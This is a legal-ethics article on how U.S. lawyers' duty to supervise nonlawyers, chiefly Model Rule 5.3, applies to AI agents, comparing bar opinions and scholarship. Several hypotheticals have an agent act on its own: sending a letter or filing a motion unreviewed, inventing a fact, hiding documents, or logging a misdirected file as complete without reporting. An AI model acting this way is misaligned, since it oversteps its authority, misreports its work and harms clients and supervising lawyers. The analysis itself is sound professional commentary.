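# Lawyers' Duty to Supervise Nonlawyer Assistants, Applied to AI Agents

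## What the rules on supervising nonlawyers require

Lawyers in the United States must supervise the nonlawyers who help them, such as paralegals, secretaries, investigators and the companies that copy or store client files. The duty comes mainly from Rule 5.3 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national organization of lawyers, drafts for the states to adopt. In *Good Help*, Fucile (2024) uses federal labor statistics to estimate that roughly 750,000 people work in private-sector legal jobs, about half of them nonlawyers.

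Since 2023, bar associations and courts have been applying Rule 5.3, together with the duties of competence and confidentiality, to artificial intelligence. The newest systems are AI agents, which take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out by searching files, sending messages or filing documents. The ABA adopted Rule 5.3 in 1983, when a lawyer's assistant was a person, so how it applies to AI depends heavily on exactly what it requires and of whom.

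### Who makes the rules, and how far each binds

Each U.S. state licenses its own lawyers, usually through its highest court, which adopts the conduct rules and oversees the discipline of lawyers who break them. Discipline is a penalty on the license, ranging from reprimand to disbarment. The ABA proposes Model Rules, but they bind no one until a state adopts them, and states often change the wording. A notice from the D.C. Court of Appeals (2026) shows the usual sequence, in which the local bar proposes amendments, in this case to D.C.'s Rule 5.3, and the court asks for public comment. Sometimes the court acts first. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) resulted from an August 2025 letter in which the California Supreme Court directed the bar to consider writing its AI guidance into the conduct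 rules.

Several other kinds of text surround the rules, and they differ in force.

| Text | Who writes it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct rule | A state's highest court, often from an ABA model | Binds every lawyer licensed there; a breach can bring discipline |
| Comment to a rule | The ABA or a state bar committee, often with the court's approval | Guides interpretation; the rule's own text prevails |
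| Ethics opinion | A committee of the ABA or of a state or local bar | Usually advisory |
| Court order | A judge, for one case or for everyone who appears in that court | Binds those lawyers; a breach can bring a sanction, such as a fine or disqualification from the case |
| Statute | A legislature | Binds as law and can add duties to those in the conduct rules |

Comments rank between the rules themselves and ethics opinions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court included the American Bar Association's (ABA) comments in its rules chapter when it rewrote the chapter in 2007, while California writes its own. *ABA Formal Opinion 498* (2021), on lawyers who practice remotely, notes in a footnote that each jurisdiction's own laws, rules and opinions control. Buckner's *Ethically Managing Your Legal Intake Support Staff* tells California lawyers that a later ABA opinion is helpful guidance but does not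 bind them. The ranking matters for AI because much of the guidance comes in the weaker forms. ABA Formal Opinion 512, the association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, is advisory. A bill on lawyers' use of AI, such as California's SB 574, has no force until it becomes a statute.

### Rule 5.3, limb by limb

Rule 5.3 has three paragraphs, which most states keep nearly word for word. Examples include the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) and the Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2014). The rule applies to any nonlawyer a lawyer employs, retains or associates with.

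A single ordinary mistake can involve all three. For example, a supervising lawyer asks a paralegal to send a client's medical file to an expert witness. The paralegal picks the wrong name from the email program's suggestions, and the file goes to opposing counsel.

Paragraph (a) requires partners, and any lawyers with comparable managerial authority, to make reasonable efforts to see that the firm has measures giving "reasonable assurance" that nonlawyers act compatibly with the lawyer's own professional obligations. For the misdirected file, the relevant measures would include training the paralegal on confidential material and having a procedure for checking recipients before an email goes out. If the firm had no such measures, its managers may have breached paragraph (a) even though none of them knew the file existed. Fucile illustrates paragraph (a) with *Daines v. Alcatel*, a federal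 case from 2000 in which a paralegal moved from one firm to the opposing firm in the same litigation. The new firm screened the paralegal from the case shortly after the move instead of before it. The court let the firm stay in the case, but only after depositions and an evidentiary hearing.

Paragraph (b) requires the lawyer with direct supervisory authority over a nonlawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's obligations. The care required depends on the risk, and the lawyer does not have to guarantee the result. A lawyer who told the paralegal that the file was sensitive, gave the expert's exact address and had reason to trust the paralegal's work has probably done enough, but handing a medical file to a new hire without instructions probably falls short. Missing instructions were decisive in *Richards v. Jain* (2001), also among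 Fucile's cases. Nobody had told a paralegal what to do on finding an opponent's privileged messages among a client's files. The paralegal viewed 972 privileged emails and moved them into the firm's case database, and the court disqualified the whole firm.

Paragraph (c) is different in kind, because it makes the lawyer responsible for the nonlawyer's act itself. It has a threshold: the act must be one that would violate the conduct rules if a lawyer had done it. A misdirected email does not always meet that test, since a lawyer who sends one despite sensible precautions has not necessarily broken the confidentiality rule. Beyond the threshold, the lawyer answers only in one of these situations:

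- The lawyer ordered the conduct, for example by telling the paralegal to send the file to opposing counsel.
- The lawyer ratified it, which means approving the specific conduct after learning of it. A lawyer who hears about the email and decides to let it stand, because the injuries in the file might encourage a settlement, has ratified it.
- The lawyer is a manager in the firm that employs the person, or directly supervises the person, and knew about it while there was still time to prevent or limit the harm, yet took no reasonable remedial action. If the paralegal raises the alarm within the hour, and the supervising lawyer never calls opposing counsel to ask for the file's deletion, this is the provision that applies.

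The last of these can be severe. In Washington's *In re VanDerbeek* (2004), a solo practitioner lost her license after she learned that the office manager was systematically overbilling clients and did nothing to correct it.

Not knowing about an assistant's misconduct gives a lawyer some protection under paragraph (c) but very little under the other two paragraphs. In *In re Trejo* (2008), which Fucile also recounts, a solo practitioner's assistant used the firm's trust account for a personal check-kiting scheme. The lawyer neither knew of the scheme nor took part in it, but the Washington Supreme Court disciplined him for failing to supervise because he had "completely abdicated all responsibility" for trust accounting to the assistant.

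These rules do not impose vicarious responsibility, which would make an employer answer for an employee's wrong without any fault of its own. *Watching Over, Watching Out* (2012), an article in the *Kansas Law Review*, makes this point about Rule 5.3. If the firm trained its staff, the supervisor gave proper instructions and everyone acted quickly once the error was found, the paralegal's slip may leave no lawyer open to discipline, even though the client has lost control of a medical file. What the client can recover depends on malpractice and employment law, which apply their own tests. Courts also do not excuse procedural errors just because a lawyer supervised in good faith. In a 2023 case, a Washington appeals court refused to excuse a late filing caused by a miscommunication between a lawyer and an assistant. For decades, ABA figures have put such administrative errors at roughly 20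 to 25 percent of malpractice claims.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.1* has the same structure but covers lawyers who supervise other lawyers. It ends with the same condition, that the lawyer knew of misconduct in time to act and did not. According to the comments in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 5. Law Firms and Associations* (2018), the managers' duty includes having procedures to detect conflicts of interest, track deadlines, account for client money and ensure that inexperienced lawyers are properly supervised. How much a firm needs depends on its size and the nature of its practice. Under the same comments, each of the rule's three paragraphs is an independent ground for discipline, and the rule does not impose vicarious responsibility.

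The two rules differ in the position of the person being supervised. Under Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer must follow the conduct rules even when a superior directs otherwise, and has a defense only for following a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question. If a junior lawyer had misdirected the medical file, the bar could have pursued both that lawyer and the supervisor. A paralegal has no law license to lose, so the ABA says in its comment to Rule 5.3 that supervision should account for nonlawyers' lack of legal training and the fact that they are not subject to professional discipline. Software is not subject to it either, so the bar can discipline only the lawyers.

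### From employees to outside services

Rule 5.3 had no counterpart in the ABA's earlier code, according to Fucile's history of the rule. In 2002 the ABA extended the managers' duty beyond partners to other lawyers with managerial authority. The larger change came as firms began to outsource work that their own staff used to do.

The American Bar Association's *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) allowed lawyers to outsource legal and nonlegal support work so long as they remained ultimately responsible for competent service to the client. It required them to supervise outside providers with the same reasonable efforts that a direct supervisor owes. The Illinois State Bar Association's *ISBA Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* paraphrases this as a duty to treat the outsiders as if they belonged to the lawyer's own firm. Spahn, a lawyer who summarizes ethics opinions, notes that the ABA's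 examples included a local photocopy shop, although overseas legal work had attracted most of the attention. The Oregon State Bar reports that the opinion suggested reference checks and background investigations for foreign providers. ABA Journal's *Do Tell* puts outsourced administrative tasks under Rule 5.3, since those providers are generally nonlawyers, and outsourced legal services under Rule 5.1.

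State bars extended the idea further to cloud storage, where the outside provider was mostly a set of servers, and generally allowed lawyers to use it with precautions. The Alaska Bar Association reasoned that handing files to a provider adds a layer of risk between the lawyer and the client's information, and that the lawyer's duties of confidentiality and competence are "not delegable."

In 2012, the ABA added comments to Model Rule 5.3 about supervising nonlawyers outside the firm. It did so on the recommendation of its Commission on Ethics 20/20, which it had set up to review the rules in light of technology and globalization. ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing* reported that the revisions changed the commentary and not the "black letter," the binding text of the rule. The rule's title also changed, from "Responsibilities Regarding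 Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance." The new comments give examples of outside nonlawyers, such as an investigative or paraprofessional service, a document management company that builds a litigation database, a printing or scanning shop, and an internet-based service that stores client information. How much oversight the lawyer owes depends on the provider's education, experience and reputation, the nature of the service, the contract terms that protect client information, and the law of the place where the work happens. Another new comment says that when the client picks the provider, the lawyer and client should agree on who will monitor it. Thomson Reuters' *Legal Outsourcing and the New Amendments to the ABA Model Rules* called monitoring a relatively new concept in the rules.

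The drafters had software partly in mind, and critics noticed at the time. MyShingle's *Proposed ABA Ethics 20/20 Rules Will Require Lawyers to Oversee and Monitor* (2011), a post on a blog for solo and small-firm lawyers, criticized the draft for extending beyond "actual people" to computerized services. It argued that if cloud storage counted as nonlawyer assistance, so must the research databases Lexis and Westlaw, and lawyers would have to supervise a search engine. In formal comments to the commission, MyShingle (2011) added that lawyers had always relied on passive services such as banks and telephones without such a duty. The ABA kept the storage example despite these objections.

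The storage example is of limited use for AI agents, because a storage service holds what a lawyer puts in it and does not draft, choose or send anything. A test based on the provider's "education, experience and reputation" also suits a person or a company better than a program. The passages of the commission's report that ABA Journal quoted are about outsourcing and the job market for lawyers. Fucile, citing the ABA's legislative history, says the new title was meant to reinforce that the rule covers independent contractors as well as employees, and finds it "clear" that the rule is about human nonlawyers under either title. On that reading, AI falls under the competence and confidentiality rules instead. The evidence from 2012 does not fully support either side of the present argument. It indicates that the ABA meant to reach companies that run software on client data, but the ABA's comments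 do not deal with software that performs the legal work itself. Still, "assistance" can describe a program's output much more easily than "assistants" can.

Because the rule varies by state, its title is a weak basis for any conclusion. California's rule still has "Assistants" in its title, and its short comment mentions only personnel such as secretaries, investigators and interns, not outside services. Yet the binding text covers a nonlawyer under a lawyer's direct supervision "whether or not an employee of the same law firm," which makes much of what the ABA left to a comment binding there. Washington also kept the old title when it adopted the 2012 comments, as did Minnesota. Florida goes further than these states by naming generative AI in its comment to *Rule 4-5.3*. An amendment that the State Bar of California proposed in 2026 would instead have lawyers instruct their nonlawyer assistants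 in the use of technology such as AI, which treats AI as something the assistant uses rather than as an assistant.

### Competence and confidentiality

Rule 1.1 requires competent representation, which it defines as the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation." In August 2012 the ABA added to comment 8 that lawyers should keep abreast of "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology," as quoted in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *ISO'S Cloud Privacy Standard*. Under the comment, lawyers need only enough understanding to choose and use a tool sensibly. The Professional Lawyer (2014) gave the example of picking a cloud service with appropriate security protocols. The lawyer owes this duty no matter who or what produced a draft. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned a lawyer over nonexistent cases produced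 by a chatbot, even though the lawyer pleaded that he had not understood how the chatbot worked.

Rule 1.6 protects information relating to the representation of a client, which covers much more than secrets or privileged conversations. A lawyer may not reveal it without the client's informed consent, meaning agreement after the lawyer has explained the risks and alternatives, unless the disclosure is a normal part of carrying out the work or falls within a listed exception. Since 2012, paragraph (c) has also required lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent inadvertent or unauthorized disclosure of the information and unauthorized access to it. What is reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak would be without further safeguards, and how expensive and inconvenient those safeguards would be. In an early test of this duty, Fucile recounts, the ABA and state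 bars advised lawyers to disable the "always listening" function that many smart speakers have when using them in the office.

These two rules make the argument over Rule 5.3's wording somewhat less important. If Fucile is right that an AI system is a tool, not an assistant, the lawyer who uses it owes competence and confidentiality directly. Rule 5.1 already requires the firm's managers to have measures that keep its lawyers within the rules, and those measures can cover how lawyers use AI. The State Bar of California proposed a comment to its Rule 5.1 to that effect. Rule 5.3 adds a developed account of delegation, in which the lawyer instructs the helper, watches the work, and steps in when something goes wrong.

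### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

The State Bar of California distinguishes generative AI tools, which create text, images or other content in response to what a user types, from agentic tools, which can carry out tasks or whole workflows without human prompting. A person still sets the goal, but the agent works out the steps and takes them.

A lawyer who needs more time to exchange evidence with the other side could ask a chatbot to draft a motion to extend the deadline, then read the draft, carefully or not, and decide whether to file it. If the lawyer instead asked an agent with access to the firm's systems to get the extension, the agent could open the case file, find the judge's scheduling order, calculate the current deadline, draft the motion, email opposing counsel to ask for consent and submit the papers through the court's electronic filing system. The firm can decide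 at which of these steps, if any, the agent must stop for approval.

An error early in such a chain carries into every step that depends on it. If the agent reads a superseded scheduling order, the motion, the email and the filing will all contain the wrong date, and each will look consistent with the others. Some steps also reach people outside the firm, so an agent can email a mistake to opposing counsel before the lawyer sees it, whereas a chatbot's mistake goes only to the lawyer unless the lawyer uses it.

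If an agent sends the misdirected medical file, a lawyer could still order the disclosure or ratify it afterward, but there is less chance to intervene. In the human version, the paralegal notices the wrong name and tells the lawyer, whereas an agent that has matched the wrong address may log the task as complete, and the lawyer may first hear of the error from the recipient. Paragraph (c) depends on actual knowledge while there is still something to avoid or mitigate, so it will apply less often the faster an agent works and the less it reports. Supervision then depends mostly on paragraphs (a) and (b), and on decisions that lawyers make before the agent starts: which files it can open, whom it can write to, and where it has to wait for a person.

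## The view that existing duties already cover AI agents

Most bar authorities that have examined AI think lawyers need no new duty to govern it. On this view, a lawyer who gives an agent unrestricted access to client files, or never checks what it sent, violates an existing rule. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), one of the few formal opinions to discuss agents by name, states that AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts existing ones in a new setting. The Alaska Bar Association said authorities in Texas, North Carolina, Missouri, the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Florida, New Jersey and New York had reached conclusions similar to its own.

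The usual reference point is ABA Formal Opinion 512, the association's first formal opinion on generative AI, which its Standing Committee on Ethics and Professional Responsibility issued on July 29, 2024. The committee explained what each existing duty requires of a lawyer who uses an AI tool, and it proposed no new rules. The duties it covered include competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candor to courts, supervision and fees. State bars have largely taken the same approach. In August 2026, National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) described a growing national consensus that the existing rules are adequate.

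### The case for leaving the rules alone

Michael Murray, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, gives the fullest academic defense of this position in *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy* (2026), an article in the *St. Mary's Journal on Legal Malpractice and Ethics*. He begins with the ABA's description of its Model Rules as "rules of reason," which lawyers should read in light of the purpose of legal representation. A rule that requires "reasonable efforts" does not refer to a particular technology, so it does not go out of date when the technology changes.

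Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) illustrates this view, since it takes much of its advice from earlier opinions on cloud storage, discarded office equipment, hidden data in electronic documents and overseas paralegals. The cloud storage opinion is the source for its list of things to check about a provider, such as whether the provider must report a breach and whether it keeps the lawyer's data after the contract ends. The advice to give outside help only the information it needs for the particular client's work comes from the opinion on overseas paralegals. The bar committee was writing about chatbots in January 2024, but the advice about limiting information suits agents even better, because an agent can open files that nobody chose to show it.

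Rules about particular technologies also tend to leave gaps. A rule written in 2023 for programs that generate text would not clearly cover a program that sends email. To avoid this problem, California's ethics committee defined the subject of its 2026 guidance to include any present or future system that generates outputs, recommendations or actions.

The bar can discipline only lawyers, so it would have nobody to hold responsible if a lawyer could blame the agent. Writing about court filings, Murray argues that neither "the AI did it" nor a lawyer's ignorance that the AI could be wrong is a viable defense. The North Carolina State Bar's *2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* (2024) similarly concludes that lawyers cannot avoid their professional responsibilities by relying on AI.

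Because reasonable care depends on the risk, the duty also grows as tools become riskier, even if no legislature or court amends it. Reasonable efforts might require nothing for a program that suggests synonyms, but for an agent that can write to opposing counsel, they might include restricting its permissions, requiring approval and reviewing a log of its actions.

The argument's weakness is that such a flexible standard gives lawyers limited help in advance. Much of the agreement also dates from 2024, when the committees had chatbots in mind. Murray argues in the abstract of a companion paper, *Exposing the Risk Surface of Agentic AI in the Practice of Law* (2026), that the risks of agents extend well beyond fabricated output and leaked confidences to unauthorized acts, misused tools and failures that cascade from one agent to another. Existing duties can still cover these risks, but the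 authorities that agree on a duty to supervise do not agree on whether a lawyer supervises the agent itself or the people and companies around it. According to HWG's *Grace Wynn Shares Insights on Agentic AI and Legal Ethics in Law360* (2025), a law firm's notice about an article by one of its lawyers, disciplinary authorities will have to decide whether a lawyer's responsibility for an agent's violation is personal or supervisory.

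### The agent as an assistant

Murray argues that an AI agent is itself a form of nonlawyer assistance covered by Rule 5.3. On this view, the lawyer would instruct the agent through prompts and standing instructions, much as they would brief a paralegal. The lawyer would then supervise the agent by monitoring its performance and reviewing its output, take responsibility for the final work, and never delegate professional judgment to it.

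Murray adds two conditions from software engineering that a human assistant would not need. Observability means that a supervisor can see what the agent is doing while it works, including which tools it uses and what data it retrieves. Traceability means that the supervisor can reconstruct the agent's steps afterward from logs. If an agent relied on a superseded scheduling order, observability would let the lawyer notice the wrong order as the agent opened it. Traceability would let the lawyer find out later where the wrong date came from and whether the error had spread to other documents. Murray argues that without both, the supervisor cannot question the agent's steps or trace its errors. If so, some agents are unfit for legal work however accurate they are, because no lawyer could supervise them.

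In Murray's main illustration, a junior associate uses an AI agent for a complex task and misses a critical error it makes. A partner supervises the associate under Rule 5.1, so a disciplinary authority could ask whether the partner properly oversaw the associate's review. Under Rule 5.3, it could also ask whether the firm had adequate policies, training and vetting for that agent. Murray concludes that the partner's exposure is "compounded," and that firms need firm-wide AI governance as well as case-by-case supervision.

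If the agent in the example is an assistant, the associate has direct authority over it and is therefore a supervisor under Rule 5.3(b), a point Murray does not dwell on. That associate may have been practicing for only six months. A firm that would never put a new associate in charge of a team of paralegals may do something similar when it gives one an agent. For the partner, though, Rules 5.1 and 5.3 lead to much the same inquiry, since the measures that Rule 5.1 requires can include policies on AI.

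The Alabama State Bar says that "AI is best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant." Its example of an agent is a system that detects a new file, drafts a discovery response, emails it to the client, calendars the deadline and updates the case records without further input from the lawyer. The bar advises lawyers to define in writing what an agent may do on its own, require a documented human checkpoint before it acts, and audit its activity logs. It also reprints ten "commandments" for legal agents, which the lawyer Steven Cordero proposed in 2025. These resemble a code of conduct for a new employee and would require an agent, among other things, to accept prompts only from the attorney, follow the conduct rules of the attorney's state and never rely on fictitious sources. Citing a caution from Cordero, the bar says that building such principles into software will not ensure compliance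 without a lawyer's oversight.

Even the Alabama bar does not consistently classify AI as a nonlawyer assistant. In the sentence after it does so, it requires managing lawyers to ensure that other lawyers and staff comply with the rules when they use AI, which makes the users the supervised parties. Elsewhere it compares an AI draft to the work of a first-year associate, who is a lawyer, and AI tools to e-discovery software and cloud platforms. Each comparison helps illustrate its point, but they imply different supervisors and different rules.

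Florida's committee was more careful, reasoning by analogy without deciding that a program is a nonlawyer assistant. It acknowledged that the state's rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as "a person," and said only that many of the standards for such assistants "provide useful guidance" for generative AI. On that basis, it advised firms to have policies for AI like those they have for staff, and lawyers to review AI work where they would review a paralegal's.

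North Carolina's committee placed AI "somewhere between" ordinary office programs, such as case management and research systems, and nonlawyer staff, such as paralegals and summer associates. It applied Rule 5.3 directly to outside software companies, so a lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their programs and services are compatible with the lawyer's professional duties. Its guidance on client disclosure came closer to treating AI as an assistant. A lawyer generally need not tell a client about using AI for ordinary tasks such as legal research, but delegating substantive tasks to AI is "akin to outsourcing legal work to a nonlawyer" and requires the client's informed consent in advance. Whether an AI system is treated more like software or more like staff thus depends partly on the task, and the treatment of an agent could change during a single assignment.

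### The agent as a tool

The other answer is that the agent is equipment. Rule 5.3 then applies to the people who use it and the company that supplies it, while the duties of competence and confidentiality cover the lawyer's own use.

The supervision section of ABA Formal Opinion 512 fits this view better. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on permissible uses of generative AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that the firm's lawyers and nonlawyers meet their professional obligations when they use it. Those efforts include training in how the tools work, what they cannot do and how to handle client data securely. The committee also cites the ABA's earlier advice on outsourcing, such as checking a vendor's references and credentials, learning about its security policies and hiring practices, and using confidentiality agreements. It says these ideas also apply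 to providers of generative AI and to the tools themselves.

The committee's advice mentioned tools as well as companies, which gives some support to the view that an AI agent is a nonlawyer assistant. But the committee applied outsourcing precautions to tools without calling them nonlawyers, and the precautions it listed suit a company much better than a tool. A lawyer can ask about a vendor's hiring practices, for example, but would learn little from the answer about whether the vendor's agent will attach the right file to an email.

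Oregon has applied the tool view to something close to a working agent. Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), a formal opinion that the bar's governors approved in February, says that lawyers may, with qualifications, use chatbots to communicate with clients and potential clients, including for marketing and intake of new clients. It lists Rule 5.3 as a rule that may cover supervision of "third parties providing chatbot services." It tells lawyers to consider both the vendor and the other companies whose software the product is built on, since client information may reach them too. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, reads the opinion as being about supervising the service provider rather than treating the agent as an "assistant."

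That is a fair account of the opinion's framework, but the Oregon State Bar goes beyond it. The bar warns that the independence of AI agents calls for greater care "to supervise" the agents themselves. It also invokes Rule 5.3 when it advises lawyers to require their approval for a chatbot's autonomous actions, a precaution aimed at the software's behavior rather than the vendor. The bar apparently considered supervising the vendor insufficient when its product might act on its own.

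The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires active oversight of AI agents without having to decide whether a program can be a nonlawyer. In a footnote, the state's ethics committee explains that it uses "supervise" in the ordinary sense unless it refers specifically to Rules 5.1, 5.2 or 5.3, and that the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents." Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, managers and supervisors are to set policies and train the lawyers and nonlawyers who use AI, including on tools that work with little or no human direction.

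According to the Oregon State Bar, the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations said in Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200 that a lawyer who lets an AI program give legal advice may be assisting a programmer in the unauthorized practice of law. The ABA's rule forbids assisting "another" in unauthorized practice, and the two associations treated the programmer, not the program, as the other party. On that reasoning, the program is only the means by which an unlicensed person practices law. This is a narrow point, but it is somewhat at odds with treating the same program as a nonlawyer under Rule 5.3.

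### Is there a consensus?

Murray describes a "broad and firm consensus among ethics authorities" that an AI tool or agent should count as an entity providing nonlawyer assistance under Rule 5.3. In a supporting footnote, Murray cites Opinion 512 and the North Carolina opinion as requiring lawyers to treat AI as a nonlawyer assistant. Neither opinion goes that far, since the ABA committee applied outsourcing precautions to providers and tools, and the North Carolina committee placed AI between software and staff. Both opinions were also written in 2024 about AI whose output a lawyer would read and use, so neither is strong evidence of a settled view on agents.

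Murray could have cited better support from Florida, where the state supreme court amended the comment to its supervision rule, effective October 28, 2024. The order, *In re: Amendments to Rules Regulating The Florida Bar*, adds "using generative artificial intelligence" to the comment's examples of using nonlawyers outside the firm. As the court adopted the comment, it has more weight than a bar committee's opinion. But the comment also treats generative AI as a tool, because it tells lawyers to consider safeguards when their assistants *use* it. The court did not change the rule's text or the instruction to consider the "education, experience and reputation of the nonlawyer." The order does not look like a considered ruling on what an AI system is, since the court described its changes as a warning to take care with generative AI, and nobody commented on the proposal when the bar published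 it.

| Authority | What the lawyer supervises | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama State Bar | The AI system as a nonlawyer assistant, and the people who use it | Rules 5.1 and 5.3 |
| Florida Bar | The AI system, by analogy with a nonlawyer assistant | Rule 5.3 as guidance |
| Florida Supreme Court | Generative AI as an example of outside nonlawyer help, and assistants who use it | Comment to Rule 5.3 |
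| North Carolina State Bar | Outside AI companies' programs and services; AI falls between software and staff | Rules 1.1 and 5.3 |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | The firm's lawyers and staff; AI providers and tools, through outsourcing precautions | Rules 5.1 and 5.3 |
| Oregon State Bar | The vendor, with lawyer approval advised for the agent's own actions | Rule 5.3 |
| State Bar of California | The firm's lawyers and staff; the agent itself as part of competence | Rules 5.1 and 5.3; Rule 1.1 |

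Only Alabama states Murray's classification outright, though Florida comes close in two ways. These authorities do agree that a lawyer must oversee AI and remains responsible for work produced with it. That agreement is useful, but it concerns the lawyer's position and does little to define the agent's.

### What depends on the choice

For a chatbot, it often makes little difference whether the AI is treated as a tool or as an assistant. If a lawyer files a brief without checking the citations, a disciplinary authority can call it incompetent use of a tool or poor supervision of an assistant and reach the same result. The distinction matters more for agents because they take actions that no lawyer has reviewed.

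The wording of Rule 5.3 could affect how a bar charges a lawyer who fails to supervise software. The ABA's version requires efforts to ensure that "the person's conduct" is compatible with the lawyer's obligations, and its paragraph (c) covers the conduct of "such a person." The lawyer could reply that the rule does not apply to software, and neither an advisory opinion nor a comment can override the rule's text. The argument is somewhat weaker in North Carolina, where the version of paragraph (b) quoted in the ethics opinion refers to "the nonlawyer's conduct." Even there, a State Bar comment to the rule covers what to do when a nonlawyer misappropriates client money, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of people. A cautious bar would also charge a breach of competence, so the wording is more likely to change the charge than to let a careless lawyer escape discipline.

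A solo lawyer with no staff is a harder case for the tool view. In a large firm, Rule 5.3 applies to the paralegals who run the agent and the vendor that supplies it. A solo lawyer has no paralegals, and if the agent runs a downloaded model on the lawyer's own computer, there may be no vendor with access to the files either. The North Carolina committee considered a firm that runs an outside company's AI on the firm's own servers, and concluded that the lawyer remains responsible for keeping the information secure wherever the program is located. That conclusion settles only confidentiality. For everything else the agent does, the tool view leaves the solo lawyer with the duty of competence and the other duties a lawyer owes personally, but nobody to supervise under Rule 5.3, whereas the assistant view treats the agent itself as the lawyer's subordinate.

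The assistant view gives the solo lawyer no more help, though it is tidier here. The Alabama State Bar says its guidance applies equally to firms of every size, but it recommends that a second lawyer or senior paralegal review AI-assisted briefs and that firms consider appointing an AI compliance coordinator. A solo lawyer would have to fill all of these roles. California's approach seems best suited to solo lawyers because every lawyer owes a duty of competence, with or without staff, and the committee has said that this duty includes supervising the agent.

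The knowledge requirement is a particular problem for the view that AI agents are nonlawyer assistants. Where responsibility under Rule 5.3(c) depends on what the lawyer knew, the Model Rules require actual knowledge, which a tribunal may infer from the circumstances. With a paralegal, establishing knowledge usually means asking who told the lawyer what, and when. But an agent may record every step in a log that the lawyer never opens, or send so many notifications that the lawyer stops reading them. A lawyer who never opened the log probably lacks actual knowledge of what it records, though one who opened and dismissed a notification might have actual knowledge of its contents.

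This gives lawyers a reason not to read the logs, since a lawyer who learns of a violation must act on it under paragraph (c). The other two paragraphs weaken that incentive, because ignoring the logs may itself be a failure of reasonable efforts, as leaving the trust account to an assistant was in *In re Trejo*. The Alabama State Bar goes further for one kind of violation. It says outsourcing legal judgment to AI can involve several rules, including where the lawyer "knew or should have known" that the AI was giving unsupervised legal advice. "Should have known" is a stricter test than the actual knowledge in paragraph (c), and it makes much better sense for a system whose records are always available.

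Paragraph (c) also makes lawyers responsible for conduct they order, but how this applies to agents is no clearer. The Oregon State Bar imagines a lawyer who gives an agent the goal of engaging a person as a client. The system creates separate agents to gather the person's information, draft an engagement letter and enter the details into the firm's client records. One of them may decide that sending the letter would advance the goal, and send it without consulting the lawyer. The lawyer would then have ordered the result without ordering that step. A disciplinary authority could say that a lawyer who sets a goal orders every foreseeable step toward it, but that would stretch paragraph (c), which refers to "the conduct involved."

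A related problem is how to treat the agent's state of mind. Paragraph (c) applies only to acts that would violate the rules if a lawyer did them, and many rules forbid only what a lawyer does knowingly or intentionally. In one of Murray's examples, an agent systematically hides relevant documents from the other side because of a bias in its algorithm. A lawyer who did that on purpose would violate the rule on fairness to opponents, but one who did it through an honest sorting error might not. Applying paragraph (c) therefore requires deciding which of these lawyers the agent resembles. This problem doesn't arise under the tool view, where only the human lawyer's knowledge and care in using the system matter.

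The last difference is how much the lawyer answers for. Rule 5.3 does not make the lawyer guarantee an assistant's work, but the bar opinions that compare AI to an assistant often go beyond the rule and describe something closer to full responsibility. Alabama holds the supervising lawyer "fully responsible for the final work product" regardless of who operated the AI, and North Carolina makes the lawyer "fully responsible" for the use and impact of AI in a client's case. Murray likewise treats the partner as responsible under Rule 5.3 for the agent's work product.

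A lawyer's responsibility for an AI agent's work comes mostly from adopting that work. The North Carolina committee explains that a lawyer who adopts an AI tool's product is professionally responsible for it, and that under the state's procedural rules, a lawyer's signature on a pleading certifies that the lawyer has read it. For court papers, it therefore matters very little whether an agent counts as an assistant or a tool. If an agent files a motion over the signature of a lawyer who never read it, the certification is false either way.

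Murray considers a similar case, in which a busy lawyer leaves routine extension motions to an agent. The agent invents a supporting fact and files the motion without the lawyer's final review. Murray concludes that the lawyer has violated Rule 3.3, the duty of candor to courts. That conclusion is open to doubt, because the ABA's rule forbids *knowingly* making a false statement to a court, and this lawyer did not know what the motion said. A charge of incompetence or a sanction under the procedural rules seems easier to support.

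Outside court, an agent can email opposing counsel, send a file to an expert or message a client without a lawyer certifying or adopting what it sends. The assistant view can be more lenient here, because a lawyer who configured and monitored the agent sensibly could point to reasonable efforts. The tool view treats the act as the lawyer's own, but the competence and confidentiality rules also require only reasonable care, so a lawyer who took it has a defense on either view. The promise that nobody can escape responsibility by blaming the AI therefore needs some qualification. There is always a lawyer to investigate under the rules, but an agent can harm a client without any lawyer having broken a rule.

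### An intake agent and an intake worker

Client intake allows a fairly direct comparison between human staff and AI agents, because the ABA addressed human intake staff shortly before Oregon addressed agents. In Formal Opinion 506 (2023), the ABA's ethics committee allowed lawyers to train and supervise nonlawyers to collect initial information from prospective clients, run a first check for conflicts of interest, and see whether the matter falls within the lawyer's practice. The nonlawyers may also answer general questions about the fee agreement and obtain the client's signature on it, as long as the prospective client always has the chance to speak with the lawyer. Certain questions must go to the lawyer, including which legal services the person needs, what a term of the agreement means, and whether the fee is negotiable.

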